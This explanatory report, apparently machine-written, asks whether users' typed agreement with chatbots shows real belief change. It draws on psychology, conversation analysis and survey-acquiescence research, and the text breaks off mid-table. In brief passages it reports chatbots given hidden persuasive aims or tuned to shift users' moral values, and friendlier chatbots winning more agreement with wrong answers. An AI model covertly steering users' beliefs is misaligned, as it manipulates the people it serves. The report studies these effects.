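# Whether users' expressed agreement in chatbot conversations reflects genuine belief change

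## What agreement in a chat is, and what it might show

People who use chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude often tell the chatbot it is right, with phrases like "good point" or "that makes sense", and sometimes they take back something they said earlier. Expressed agreement is anything a user writes in the chat that accepts, concedes or endorses what the chatbot said. Belief change is a shift in what a person holds true, or in how confidently they hold it, that exists outside the conversation that produced it. Psychologists have known since at least the 1950s that people can voice agreement without changing their minds. This now matters in practice because chat logs are plentiful but record only what users and chatbots wrote. Researchers who study persuasion want to tell from a transcript whether a chatbot changed someone's mind, and companies that run chatbots search their logs for conversations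 in which a user came to believe something false or dangerous.

Take an invented case. A mother tells a chatbot that sugar makes children hyperactive, and that she has seen it at every birthday party. The chatbot answers at length. It describes trials in which neither parents nor children knew who had eaten sugar, reports that behaviour did not differ, and adds that a party would excite children without any cake. She writes "ok, fair point, thanks" and closes the window. Any of these may have happened:

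- She no longer believes that sugar makes children hyperactive.
- She still believes it, a little less firmly.
- She accepts that parties are a poor test and keeps the belief, which rested on other things as well.
- She was being polite.
- She assumed that the chatbot knew better and went along without weighing the trials, which is conversational deference.
- She had read enough and wanted to stop.
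- She was playing a part, perhaps trying out her sister's opinion before a family lunch.
- She had agreed with the chatbot all along and wanted to see what it would answer.
- She misread the answer, and agreed with something that the chatbot did not say.

Users may misread which side a chatbot is taking. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports a noticeable gap between the side an AI's answer took and the side participants thought it took.

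Several of these can be true at once, since a polite person may also be a little less sure than before. Deference is hard to classify because people can come to believe something on trust. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) treats deference to a seemingly impartial AI as one possible cause of the large drops in conspiracy belief after conversations with chatbots. Knowing that the mother deferred would therefore not show whether she changed her mind.

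### Belief and belief ratings

A belief is something a person holds true, with more or less confidence. Researchers cannot observe beliefs directly, so they usually rely on belief ratings, in which people report how confident they are that a statement is true, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing, and a language model restated it as a single claim. Participants rated that claim before and after the conversation, using a slider from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"), with 50 labeled "uncertain". The measured change is the difference between the two ratings.

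A person can lose confidence in a statement without changing sides. Someone who drops from 90% to 60% confident that it is true still thinks it more likely true than false. Someone who drops from 55% to 45% has moved a third as far but now leans the other way. Either might write "fair point". A study that counts only people who switch sides will miss the first person's larger shift, and one that reports only the average shift will not show who switched. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* measures separately whether the user and AI agree and how strongly the user holds the belief.

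A single slider also can't distinguish a person who has weighed the evidence and found it even from one who has never thought about the question, since both may answer 50. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) asked 1,035 people to rate their belief and, separately, their confidence, before and after a conversation with a chatbot that gave everyday advice, in some cases with a hidden aim. They preferred a continuous slider to a short list of options because answers on matters of personal opinion tend to bunch at the ends of a short scale, which hides small shifts.

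The statement participants rate matters as much as the scale they rate it on. In the earlier conspiracy experiments, the rated claims often included the evidence participants had cited. Costello and colleagues recognized that a participant could learn that one piece of evidence was wrong and lower the rating, yet believe the theory as strongly as before, just as the mother could say "fair point" without changing her mind. When they left the cited evidence out of the claim, the fall in belief persisted.

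Participants who guess what the researcher hopes for may adjust their ratings to match, which psychologists call a demand effect. But a rating has advantages over a line in a chat. It refers to a specific statement, the person gives it to someone other than the chatbot, and researchers can compare it with an earlier rating.

### What users write, and what they leave out

A concession is expressed agreement that gives up all or part of a position the user had stated. An acknowledgement, such as "okay", shows that the user has received the message but gives no view on it. Thanks usually do the same more politely, and people thank others even for answers they think are wrong. The mother's reply contains all three. Only "fair point" is a concession, and she does not say which point she means.

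For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs of harm. They gave a language model rules for judging when a user had really come to believe something false. Under these rules, "good point", "that makes sense" and "I hadn't considered that" count as engagement with an idea, while "I'm convinced now" counts as conviction if the belief is false. Lines spoken in role-play do not count, and the model is told to answer "unknown" when in doubt. This distinction is sensible, but people also type things like "I'm convinced now" to end an argument, without having changed their minds.

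Most users don't say whether a chatbot's challenge changed their mind. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) selected replies from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT, in which the chatbot clearly challenged a position the user had stated. Among users who answered, 20.5% pushed back by doubting or disputing what the chatbot said or insisting on their own view. Only 2.1% wrote an acknowledgement, and the large majority did neither. Other users left without answering, slightly more often after a challenge than after an endorsement. They may have changed their minds, lost patience or left for an unrelated reason.

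A user's silence is therefore poor evidence that their beliefs didn't change. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that people's moral judgements shifted after they talked with a chatbot tuned to shift them, yet the 53 participants in one comparison found it no more convincing than a neutral chatbot. A sample of that size could miss a modest difference, so some of them may well have noticed one. Chat logs may also be incomplete because, as Sharma and colleagues note, a person who acts on bad advice may never return to the chat to mention it.

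A user may also show agreement by building on a claim. Suppose the mother returns ten minutes later and asks for a note to other parents explaining that sugar does not make children hyperactive. Nobody had asked for her opinion, and politeness did not require the request, so it seems better evidence of belief change than "fair point". She might still want the note for someone else's sake, or to see how the other side would put it. Under Sharma and colleagues' rules, which are strict here too, a user's report of having already acted on a false belief counts as evidence, but a plan to act does not.

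### Compliance, identification and internalisation

For much of the 1950s, the social psychologist Herbert Kelman studied the difference between what people say under influence and what they think afterwards. *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction* (Kelman, 1953) describes an experiment with seventh-grade pupils in New Haven. The pupils heard a man argue that jungle comics were better reading for younger children than superhero comics, which most children preferred. They then wrote short essays giving their own opinions. Some classes learned that everyone who wrote in favour of jungle comics would get a cinema pass, and others that only a few of them would. When the pass was certain, 61 of 76 pupils agreed with the speaker in their essays, compared with 49 of 72 when it was unlikely.

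Kelman measured the pupils' attitudes before the talk, and a woman who did not mention the essays measured them again about a week after it. Attitudes moved by an average of 2.56 points in the sure-reward classes, where more pupils had agreed in their essays, and 4.52 in the others. The difference between the groups was statistically uncertain until Kelman adjusted for their different shares of agreeing pupils. Within each group, however, pupils who had agreed changed more than those who had not. Agreement was thus somewhat informative about individual pupils but misleading about which group had changed more. Comparing two chatbots by how often users write "you're right" could likewise give the wrong answer about which one changes users' beliefs more.

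Psychologists call the inner side of such change private acceptance, which means holding the view whether or not anyone is listening. Kelman came to find a simple split between public conformity and private acceptance too coarse. He replaced it with three processes in *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958) and defined them more fully in *Processes of Opinion Change* (1961).

Compliance is going along with someone to win a good reaction or avoid a bad one. People who comply learn to say what is expected of them, whatever they privately believe, and they say it only when they can be observed by whoever is influencing them.

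In identification, a person really believes an opinion, but adopts it because it belongs to a relationship that forms part of their self-image, such as that between a patient and a doctor or a member and a party. They express the opinion when acting in that role, and it stays separate from the rest of their values. A modern example might be a user who treats a chatbot as a close confidant and shares its opinions for as long as the relationship lasts.

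In internalisation, a person accepts a view because its content fits their values or helps solve a problem. The view then no longer depends on whoever supplied it. Kelman was careful not to equate this with good reasoning, since a prejudice that suits a paranoid outlook can be internalised in the same way.

*Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) describes the 1958 experiment that tested these predictions. Black first-year college students heard one of four recorded interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. The speaker came across as controlling rewards, attractive, credible, or none of these. Each student then filled in three questionnaires: one when the speaker could see the answers, one when he couldn't but the student had him in mind, and one when neither was true. Students who had heard the speaker with control over rewards showed the change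 when he could see their answers. For the attractive speaker, having him in mind was enough. For the credible speaker, the change did not depend on either condition.

A chat resembles the questionnaire completed under the speaker's surveillance, because the chatbot receives every word the person writes and its last message is still on the screen. All three of Kelman's processes predict agreement in that setting. Their predictions differ only later, when the person is talking to somebody else or thinking alone, so a transcript alone cannot show which process produced the agreement. Kelman also stressed that real cases mix the three. Later theorists have drawn somewhat different distinctions. In *Attitude change*, Wood (2000) found them converging on three motives: a coherent and favourable view of oneself, good relations with other people, and an understanding of the issue.

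### How far the words should move an estimate

Expressed agreement can fall well short of proof and still be evidence. Its strength depends on how much more often people write the words when their belief has changed than when it has not. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P("you're right" | belief changed) ÷ P("you're right" | belief not changed)

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 people talk with a chatbot and 10% of them change their minds. Half of those 100 people write "you're right", and so do 20% of the 900 who have not changed their minds. That makes 50 and 180 people, so about 22% of the 230 who wrote the words had changed their minds. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.2, or 2.5, which raises the odds of a change from 1 to 9 to 2.5 to 9. The probability of a change is therefore higher among people who wrote the words, at about 22% instead of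 10%, but anyone who took the words at face value would be wrong nearly four times in five. Of the 770 people who did not write them, 50 had also changed their minds.

How strongly a user's agreement indicates belief change depends on two rates: how often users say they agree when their belief has changed, and how often they say so when it has not. The evidence in the rest of this report concerns these rates. Suppose 10% of users changed their belief, and half of those wrote "you're right". If only 5% of the unchanged users wrote it too, the words would raise the probability that a user's belief had changed from 10% to about 53%. If half of the unchanged users wrote it, the probability would stay at 10%.

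Comparing chatbots is harder still, because users who haven't changed their minds may express agreement more often with one chatbot than with another. If a friendlier chatbot persuades just as many people, but 30% of the unpersuaded write "you're right" to it, the share of all users who write it rises from 23% to 32% without any additional belief change.

Companies that look for harm are looking for something rare. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that one conversation in 1,000 leaves a user with a new and false belief. Words with a likelihood ratio of 2.5 raise that to about one in 400, which is little help in choosing which conversations to examine. A company needs phrases that unpersuaded people hardly ever write, and Sharma and colleagues use strict rules to try to find them. But such rules miss everyone who changed their mind and said only "ok, thanks", and the software that sorts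 the conversations may make further mistakes.

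## Why people agree without being persuaded

Research on ordinary conversation suggests that people may often write "you're right" without changing their beliefs, because agreeing is usually easier than objecting and because words like "okay" and "thanks" serve purposes other than expressing an opinion. Most of this research covers conversations between people, and it applies only partly to chatbots.

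### Agreement as the easier reply

In *Agreeing and Disagreeing with Assessments* (1984), Anita Pomerantz used recordings of everyday talk to examine how people respond to someone else's opinion. People usually agreed at once and in plain words. When they disagreed, they delayed with a pause or a "well", and they softened the disagreement or put some agreement first, as in "yes, but". Conversation analysts call this pattern a preference for agreement. The term describes a regularity in how people talk, so a speaker who follows it may privately want to object.

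In a lecture published in 1987, Harvey Sacks showed that both people in a conversation work to reach agreement. In one of his examples, someone asks whether a place has a good cook, hears a pause, and adds "nothing special?" The other person can then agree by saying "no." A chatbot reply that ends with "Does that make sense?" likewise makes "yes" the easy answer.

The preference for agreement has exceptions. When people criticize themselves, the expected reply is to disagree, so a user who answers a chatbot's apology with "no, you were right the first time" may only be following that convention.

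Pomerantz also found that agreements differ in strength. Someone who hears that the weather is beautiful and answers "gorgeous" is praising it more strongly than the first speaker did. Replies that only match the first opinion, or weaken it, often lead into a disagreement. The mother's "Fair point" in the earlier example about sugar is one of these weaker agreements. In person, a listener might have noticed her hesitate and waited for the "but". A transcript has no tone of voice, and a long gap before a typed reply may only mean that she was reading. If she closes the window before typing her objection, the log contains only her agreement.

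Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson proposed a reason for all this softening in *Politeness* (1987). People have what they called face, which has two sides: a wish for others to approve of them (positive face) and a wish to act without interference (negative face). Disagreement threatens the other person's positive face, since it implies that they are wrong. Speakers therefore reach for token agreement, vague opinions and white lies. Brown and Levinson expressed the seriousness of a threat as a sum:

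W = D + P + R

Here W is the weight of the threat, D the social distance between the two people, P the power the listener has over the speaker, and R how much the culture regards the act as an imposition. The theory predicts more politeness as W increases. A man who would say "rubbish" to his brother might say "I hadn't thought of it like that" to his doctor, even though his opinion is the same.

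Speakers also have their own face to protect, and admitting a mistake damages it. An unpersuaded person should therefore be less willing to concede a point than to agree on something they had never taken a position on. Politeness theory gives some support to treating "I was wrong about that" as better evidence of belief change than "good point". Some users may not feel they can lose face in front of a chatbot, which would weaken this argument.

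Later researchers usually divide polite wording into negative politeness, which minimises imposition, and positive politeness, which builds rapport. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) reports that language models rely on negative politeness even where people prefer positive politeness. This human preference matters when reading transcripts because people often build rapport through praise, and a sentence such as "I love this idea, and I wonder whether we could also..." can introduce a complete rejection.

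### "Okay" and "thanks"

Two people in conversation have to keep checking that they understand each other. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, called this grounding. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood, to whatever standard the occasion requires. Acceptance in this sense involves no belief. They listed five main kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest:

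1. continuing to pay attention
2. starting on a relevant next turn
3. an acknowledgement such as "uh huh" or "yeah"
4. showing what one has understood, for example by paraphrasing it
5. repeating the words exactly

Even the strongest of these is compatible with thinking the speaker wrong. A barrister can restate the other side's case perfectly.

Such signals are very common in speech. Clark and Schaefer drew on a large collection of recorded British conversations, in which listeners to long turns gave an acknowledgement after a median of only nine words. People who had asked a question followed 41% of the answers with something like "m". Counting each "yeah" and "m" as agreement would greatly overstate how often these speakers were persuaded.

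Typed chat removes much of the need for such signals. A chatbot's answer arrives as a block, so the user cannot murmur "mhm" halfway through. David Traum, a computer scientist who works on dialogue systems, notes that the frequency of acknowledgements varies widely with the medium, and Huang found very few of them among replies to a challenge. Typing "okay" takes a small effort, but the word can still express either understanding or agreement, as it can in speech. Traum's own account of dialogue came to include simple acceptances that express both.

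*Redundancy in Collaborative Dialogue*, a study of real problem-solving conversations, found that listeners frequently did not say whether they accepted a proposal, so speakers had to infer it from what the listeners did next. Similarly, a user who asks a chatbot for help with the second step of a plan has probably accepted the first step, at least for the purposes of the task.

Thanks can express gratitude, but they also help people end a conversation. Sacks and Schegloff (1973), in *Opening up closings*, pointed out that people have to bring a conversation to a close. Typically one person says something like "okay" that raises no new topic, the other raises none either, and they can then say goodbye. Thanks work well as the first of these moves. The anthropologist Dell Hymes remarked in 1971 that the British "thank you" was becoming a formal marker of the stages of an interaction, sometimes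 with little thanking left in it. In one of Clark and Schaefer's examples, a caller takes down a bank's address piece by piece and ends with "thanks very much". The caller is acknowledging that they have the address, and persuasion isn't involved.

Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, analysed English conversations that people had with a range of language models on a free website between April and August 2023. Users who said thanks typically did so in their last message. Thanks became more frequent from the first message to the second, and again by the fourth, then levelled off. Schneider and colleagues suggest that people begin by treating the model as a machine and shift towards treating it as a person once they have read its fluent reply. Part of the rise may also be because users have nothing to thank the model for in their first message.

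Users often thank a chatbot to end the conversation, so their thanks are weak evidence of persuasion. A user who has given up on the argument may write "thanks, that's helpful" just as a persuaded user would.

### Politeness towards machines

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford argued that people apply social rules to computers automatically, even when they know better. Their best-known experiment drew on how students judge a class more kindly when the teacher asks about it than when somebody else does. In *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999), a text-only computer presented students with 20 facts about American culture and then gave them a 12-question test. It marked the same eight answers correct for everyone and displayed praise for its own teaching. Ten students then rated the computer on the machine they had just used, ten on an identical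 machine in another room, and ten with pencil and paper.

Students who rated a computer on that same computer gave it 5.6 on average, compared with 4.5 from those who moved to another computer to rate it. Their ratings also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign that they were less honest. Since the program never called itself "I" or claimed to have feelings, the result suggested that people are polite to almost anything that asks for their opinion.

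The result did not hold up when Evelien Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 people in the Netherlands. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) reports an average of 5.7 on both the same computer and the other one. The replication was large enough that it would probably have detected a medium-sized effect, but it could have missed a small one. Heyselaar attributes the original result to novelty, since a computer that praised itself was strange in the early 1990s and people stop responding socially to a technology as they get used to it.

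The replication's result is hard to interpret because both of its averages match the original study's polite group rather than its blunter one. Perhaps the newer participants liked the tutor more. Or, as Heyselaar suggests, people may now assume that all computers are connected, in which case participants may have been polite in both rooms. Age may matter too. Her participants averaged 22.7 years old, and a preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, finds that adults under 30 no longer treat computers socially, while older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51, still do.

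A desktop tutor that displays fixed text is also a poor stand-in for a chatbot that writes "I" and answers whatever the user types. Studies of conversation with language models have had mixed results. According to *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026), people adapt their wording to a language model about as much as to another person, across eight languages. This adaptation is largely unconscious, so a user may pick up a chatbot's vocabulary without adopting its opinions.

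People seem to show less deliberate courtesy to chatbots than to other people. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared messages that customers wrote to human agents with messages to chatbots. A language model scored each message from 1 to 5, and those to humans scored 14.5% higher on politeness and formality but were no more informative, clear or emotional. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) reviews earlier work in which people similarly reserved softened phrasing for human listeners. It also mentions a study in which women using ChatGPT for tasks tended to hedge, while men tended to make direct requests. If such habits extend to agreement, "that makes sense" could be weaker evidence of belief change from one user than from another.

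The messages in Zhang and Yu's study came from customers explaining what they wanted. Someone who leaves "please" out of a request to a chatbot may still be uncomfortable telling it that it is wrong. The study therefore gives only indirect evidence about what people do when a chatbot contradicts them.

People manage the impression they make on others, which may lead them to agree without being persuaded. They might feel less need to do this with a machine. In *It's only a computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues tested their prediction that patients would be less afraid to disclose things to a virtual interviewer and would try less hard to look good. All participants talked to an animated interviewer on a screen, but the researchers led some to believe that a person was operating it and others that it was automatic. Those who believed it was automatic reported less fear of disclosure and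 less effort to manage impressions. They also showed sadness more openly, and observers judged them more willing to disclose.

These findings suggest that face-saving agreement is probably rarer with chatbots than with people, and that "you're right" is somewhat better evidence of persuasion when said to a chatbot. How much better is unknown, since none of these studies counted insincere agreement. Other causes of insincere agreement should still apply with chatbots. People still need to end conversations, and they may defer to a machine more readily than to a person if they think it knows more. Participants in experiments also usually know that researchers will read what they write, so they still have a human audience.

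### A warmer chatbot and the same wrong answers

If users respond socially to chatbots, a friendlier one should get more agreement for the same content. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) came close to testing this in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country ranks second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question and was wrong on three of the six. About half of the participants saw answers in a neutral tone. The others saw the same answers rewritten with emojis and emotional words, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could question the chatbot, search the web or consult another AI system before choosing.

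When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant chose its answer (a coefficient of 0.72 on the log-odds scale, p = .030). Someone with a 40% chance of choosing the neutral version's wrong answer would have about a 58% chance with the warm version. Given the standard error, the true increase in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from slight to almost fourfold. The effect was nearly as large when the chatbot was right, but it fell just short of statistical significance (p = .057). The effect also fell short when Yazan and colleagues pooled all the answers (p = .077).

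Warmth had no significant effect on accuracy, even on the questions the chatbot got wrong. Each question had four options, so some people who agreed with the chatbot's wrong answer might otherwise have picked a different wrong answer, and agreement could rise without accuracy falling as much. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest fall.

"Agreement" in this study means that the participant's final answer matched the chatbot's, regardless of what they typed in the chat, and many typed nothing. Choosing an answer on a form is a firmer commitment than writing "good point", and the chatbot gave no sign of approval or disapproval, so politeness alone seems unlikely to explain the agreement. Yazan and colleagues think that warmth swayed people who were unsure, which fits their finding that participants who went along with a wrong answer tended to be less confident in their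 choice. These participants may have chosen the chatbot's answer as their best guess without much believing it.

The way participants checked answers suggests that some people defer to chatbots out of habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted a non-AI website for every question, and 63 never did. Checking had no detectable link to whether the chatbot was right. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check and more likely to accept a wrong answer.

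The warmth result is a reason for caution when comparing chatbots by how often users agree with them. The two versions gave the same information and differed only in manner, yet one probably got more agreement. Participants rated even the neutral chatbot fairly warm, at 4.78 out of 7, compared with 5.66 for the warm one.

### Belief that follows agreement

People may say they agree while believing something else. Social psychologists have also studied people who say something for a reason other than believing it, and later come to believe it.

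The classic experiment is *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959). Students spent an hour on deliberately dull tasks, such as turning pegs a quarter-turn at a time. The experimenter then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks had been enjoyable. The students later gave their real opinion of the tasks on a scale from −5 to +5. The average rating was +1.35 among those paid $1, −0.05 among those paid $20, and −0.45 among those who had not lied.

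Leon Festinger attributed the result to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two conflicting thoughts. A student who was paid $20 to call a boring task fun can explain his statement by the money. One who was paid $1 has a weaker reason for saying it, and he can ease the discomfort by deciding that the task was not so bad. Kelman's comic-book experiment had produced a similar pattern six years earlier, when classes that were sure of a reward agreed more but changed their attitudes less.

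Daryl Bem thought that attitudes could change without this discomfort. In his self-perception theory, people often infer their own attitudes as an outsider would, from what they did and the pressure they were under. A person with no firm view who notices that she has just agreed with a statement may conclude that she believes it. The theory works best when the original attitude is weak, because someone who already knows what she thinks doesn't need to infer it.

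A third line of research concerns speakers who adjust what they say to their audience. In "Saying Is Believing" (1978), Tory Higgins and William Rholes had students read an ambiguous description of a man and then describe him to somebody who supposedly liked or disliked him. The students slanted their descriptions to suit that person's opinion. Later, their own memories and impressions of the man shifted towards what they had written, and the shift grew with time. Students who expected to write a description but never did showed no such effect.

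Gerald Echterhoff and colleagues later asked whether the speaker's motive matters. *How Communication Goals Determine When Audience Tuning Biases Memory* (2008) compared people who adjusted a message to reach a common understanding with people who did it for other reasons, including politeness, payment and obeying an obvious demand. Memory followed the message more in the first group. The speakers' trust in the audience's view as a guide to the truth explained the difference.

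That result suggests that users who agree with a chatbot only out of politeness are less likely to come to believe what they agreed to than users who defer to it as a reliable judge. Politeness and deference are hard to tell apart in a transcript.

The evidence for dissonance is weaker than its fame suggests. In a replication project published in 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues had 4,898 people in 39 laboratories write essays. Dissonance theory predicts that people who argue against their own opinion will change it more if they feel free to refuse. The project found no significant difference between people given a lot of choice and people given little, but both groups ended up closer to the position they had argued for than people who had written on a neutral subject. Writing the essay seems to have changed their answers, whether or not they felt responsible for writing it. They may have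 persuaded themselves with their own arguments, although some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

A two-word reply in a chat is unlikely to trigger any of these processes. The mother who types "fair point" can easily put her reply down to politeness, and she has not argued for anything. Her agreement would be more likely to become real if she had no firm opinion to begin with, regarded the chatbot as a good judge of the evidence, and explained in her own words why sugar is not to blame. The note to other parents could serve as that explanation if she wrote it herself. If she forwards one written by the chatbot, she skips the explaining, which is the part that seems to change minds.

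## What survey experiments show about saying yes

People can agree out of politeness, deference or a wish to finish, without being persuaded. Studies of ordinary conversation rarely count how often this happens, but survey researchers can estimate it. Some respondents agree with a statement regardless of its content, a tendency known as acquiescence, which researchers measure by presenting opposite statements to similar groups of people.

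### Statements and their opposites

Researchers randomly split a sample in half. They might ask one half whether they agree that sugar makes children hyperactive, and the other half whether they agree that it does not. Because the split is random, both halves should contain about the same share of people who believe that it does. If everyone answered according to their beliefs, the two rates of agreement would add up to about 100%.

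Suppose instead that 60% agree with the first statement and 55% with the second. The total is 115%, and the extra 15 points imply that 15% of people say yes to either statement. Without them, 45% of the sample agree with the first statement and 40% with the second. True support for the first statement is then 45 out of 85, or about 53%. If p and q are the two rates of agreement:

share who say yes to anything = p + q − 1

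true support = (1 − q) ÷ (2 − p − q)

This calculation assumes that everyone else answers consistently and that nobody rejects both statements. If 20% of people said yes to anything and 5% said no to anything, the total would still be 115%, so the 15% is the first group's share minus the second's. The 53% also assumes that the people who say yes to anything hold the same mix of beliefs as everyone else. Finally, the calculation assumes that the two statements are exact opposites, but a parent who thinks sugar affects some children and not others could reasonably accept or reject both.

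Acquiescence distorts estimates of rare beliefs most. If 1% of people believed a statement and 15% of the rest said yes to anything, about 16% would agree with it, but only about one in 16 of those who agreed would believe it.

Another method compares an agree/disagree question with a forced choice, which names the alternatives and asks people to pick one. This method doesn't require a reversed statement, but the forced choice also shows people an alternative they might not have thought of. Some of the difference between the two formats may therefore come from seeing the other side. Like an agree/disagree question, a chatbot that argues for only one side doesn't present the alternative.

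### How many people say yes to anything

In 1960 the sociologists Lenski and Leggett described a Detroit survey that included two contradictory statements, placed far apart in the interview. Nearly 8% of respondents agreed with both. Lenski and Leggett had predicted this because they thought people of low status would defer to middle-class interviewers.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser used the forced-choice method in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), with data from the 1974 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. When interviewers asked people whether they agreed that most men are better suited emotionally for politics than most women, 47.0% agreed. When the question also offered the options that the sexes are equally suited or that women are better suited, 33.1% chose men. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott,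 1988) reports almost the same gap in a 1982 repeat of the test, in which 37.7% agreed and 24.4% chose men.

The gap was wider among people with less schooling. In 1982 it was 22 points for those with less than twelve years of school and four points for those with more than twelve. But the link with education was statistically borderline in 1974 and weaker still in later telephone surveys.

Acquiescence also varies between ethnic groups. In six question-wording experiments within a 1997 survey of 1,986 adults in Kazakhstan, it appeared in the whole sample but was stronger among ethnic Kazakhs than ethnic Russians. If the survey had used only agree/disagree questions, part of that difference could have looked like a difference of opinion.

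*Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (Hill and Roberts, 2025; first published in 2023 and later corrected) reports more recent experiments on beliefs about politics and conspiracies. People in the United States and China were given either a statement or its reverse. Across 53 questions in six surveys, the belief looked more common when agreeing meant endorsing it than when disagreeing did, on all but one question. For example, 64% accepted the true statement that the FBI director had told Congress about new emails on Hillary Clinton's server shortly before the 2016 election, but 22% rejected the statement that he had not. Part of that gap may reflect uncertainty, because Hill and Roberts counted "don't know" and "not sure" as failing to endorse the belief.

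Hill and Roberts proposed correcting for acquiescence by averaging the share of people who agree with a statement and the share who reject its reverse. In the sugar example, 60% agree with the statement and 45% reject its reverse, which gives 52.5%, close to the earlier 53%. The two methods differ more for rare beliefs. If nobody believed a statement and 15% said yes to anything, averaging would still put belief at 7.5%. Their method assumes that acquiescence raises agreement with the statement above true belief by as much as it lowers rejection of the reverse below it. They acknowledge that they have not tested this assumption.

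The size of the effect also depends on who answers. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, repeated part of the American study in August 2025 with 2,193 people from the original online platform and 3,036 from a panel with a better record for quality. The gap between the two wordings was 14.7 points in the original data, 11.7 in the repeat on the original platform, and 4.9 on the better panel. More than half of the apparent acquiescence on the original platform may therefore come from the kind of respondents it attracts.

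### Low effort or deference

The psychologist Jon Krosnick argued that survey respondents acquiesce mainly to save effort. Answering a question well means understanding it, searching one's memory and weighing what comes to mind. Many respondents instead settle for an answer that is good enough, which Krosnick called satisficing, a term he borrowed from the economist Herbert Simon. Krosnick proposed that people who hear a statement tend to look first for reasons it might be true, so those who stop early have found only reasons to agree.

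The other explanation is that people may agree out of courtesy or deference. In a chatbot conversation, a user who says yes to save effort has probably not changed their mind, but one who defers may have.

A link between less education and saying yes could reflect either low effort or deference. Researchers have often taken it as evidence of low effort, on the theory that less educated people find survey questions harder. But less educated people may also have lower status than the interviewer, which is why Lenski and Leggett expected them to defer.

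Recent findings linking education to acquiescence have also proved unreliable. Hill and Roberts at first reported more acquiescence among less educated people. Cruz and colleagues then noticed that the survey company had coded the education of 14 respondents as −3105. When Hill and Roberts corrected this, acquiescence appeared, to their surprise, to be higher among more educated people. Cruz and colleagues found the same pattern when they returned to the original platform, but found no link with education on the better panel. They concluded that the pattern came from careless and dishonest respondents, including some who falsely claimed postgraduate degrees.

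One of the new questions concerned the rumour that immigrants were eating pets in Springfield, Ohio. On the original platform, people who said they had a postgraduate degree were nearly 25 points more likely to endorse a false claim about the rumour when agreeing meant endorsing it. Other groups on that platform showed no such gap, nor did any group on the better panel.

Cruz and colleagues also tested whether educated people might defer to the researcher because they remember a political controversy but not its details, and so trust the details in the researcher's statement. If so, acquiescence should have been weaker for recent, well-known stories, but the results did not fit that pattern. Acquiescence also did not correlate with political knowledge. These results are evidence against this kind of deference among educated people, but they provide little evidence about whether someone might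 give way to an interviewer in the room.

Carelessness does not fully explain acquiescence either. On the better panel, a gap of about five points remained even among people who had passed every attention check. In Hill and Roberts's surveys, acquiescence persisted when people could earn money for correct answers, which should discourage both carelessness and agreement out of courtesy. But money cannot help people who don't know the answer, and some of them may default to yes.

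Spoken interviews come closer to conversation. In *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*, Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025) analysed 67 interviews in which people answered draft survey questions and then explained how they had understood them. One question asked how important it was that people be judged by their own actions. In 41 interviews, the interviewer followed each question by suggesting an unlikely reading, such as "did you think primarily about the judgments of strangers?" In the other 26, the interviewer asked openly whom the person had pictured doing the judging.

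People accepted the suggested interpretation, wholly or in part, 45.2% of the time. Those who got the open question mentioned it 22.8% of the time and gave it as their only interpretation 9.6% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because recognising a thought is easier than recalling it, but the questions had just been asked, so people had little time to forget what they had in mind.

People without a bachelor's degree accepted 53% of the suggested readings, while people with one accepted 31%. Education made little difference when the question was open-ended. Conrad and colleagues had also expected Latino respondents to accept more suggestions than non-Latino white respondents, partly because of cultural norms of agreeableness. None of the three Latino groups did, and Cuban Americans accepted fewer. This is some evidence against courtesy as the explanation, but it is weak because the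 sample included only ten non-Latino white people.

This evidence supports low effort better than deference as an explanation for saying yes in online surveys, where careless respondents are common and no interviewer is present. The same may not be true in live conversation, and none of these experiments varied the interviewer's standing while keeping the questions equally difficult.

### When a chatbot conducts the interview

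*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2024 survey of 1,800 Americans, conducted through a text chatbot. The survey asked about the country's most important problem, the economy, news sources and people's jobs. In one of three versions, the chatbot sorted each free-text answer into a category and asked whether it had understood correctly. Someone who complained about the price of groceries might be asked whether they meant the cost of living, and would choose "yes" or "no".

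Participants said yes to between 92% and 96% of these interpretations, depending on the question. Three human coders independently labelled a sample of 100 answers to each question, and their majority view supported far fewer of the chatbot's interpretations:

| Question | Participants who said yes | Human coders who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem | 96% | 80% |
| Whether the economy is good or bad | 96% | 91% |
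| Reason for that view | 96% | 67% |
| Preferred news source | 93% | 61% |
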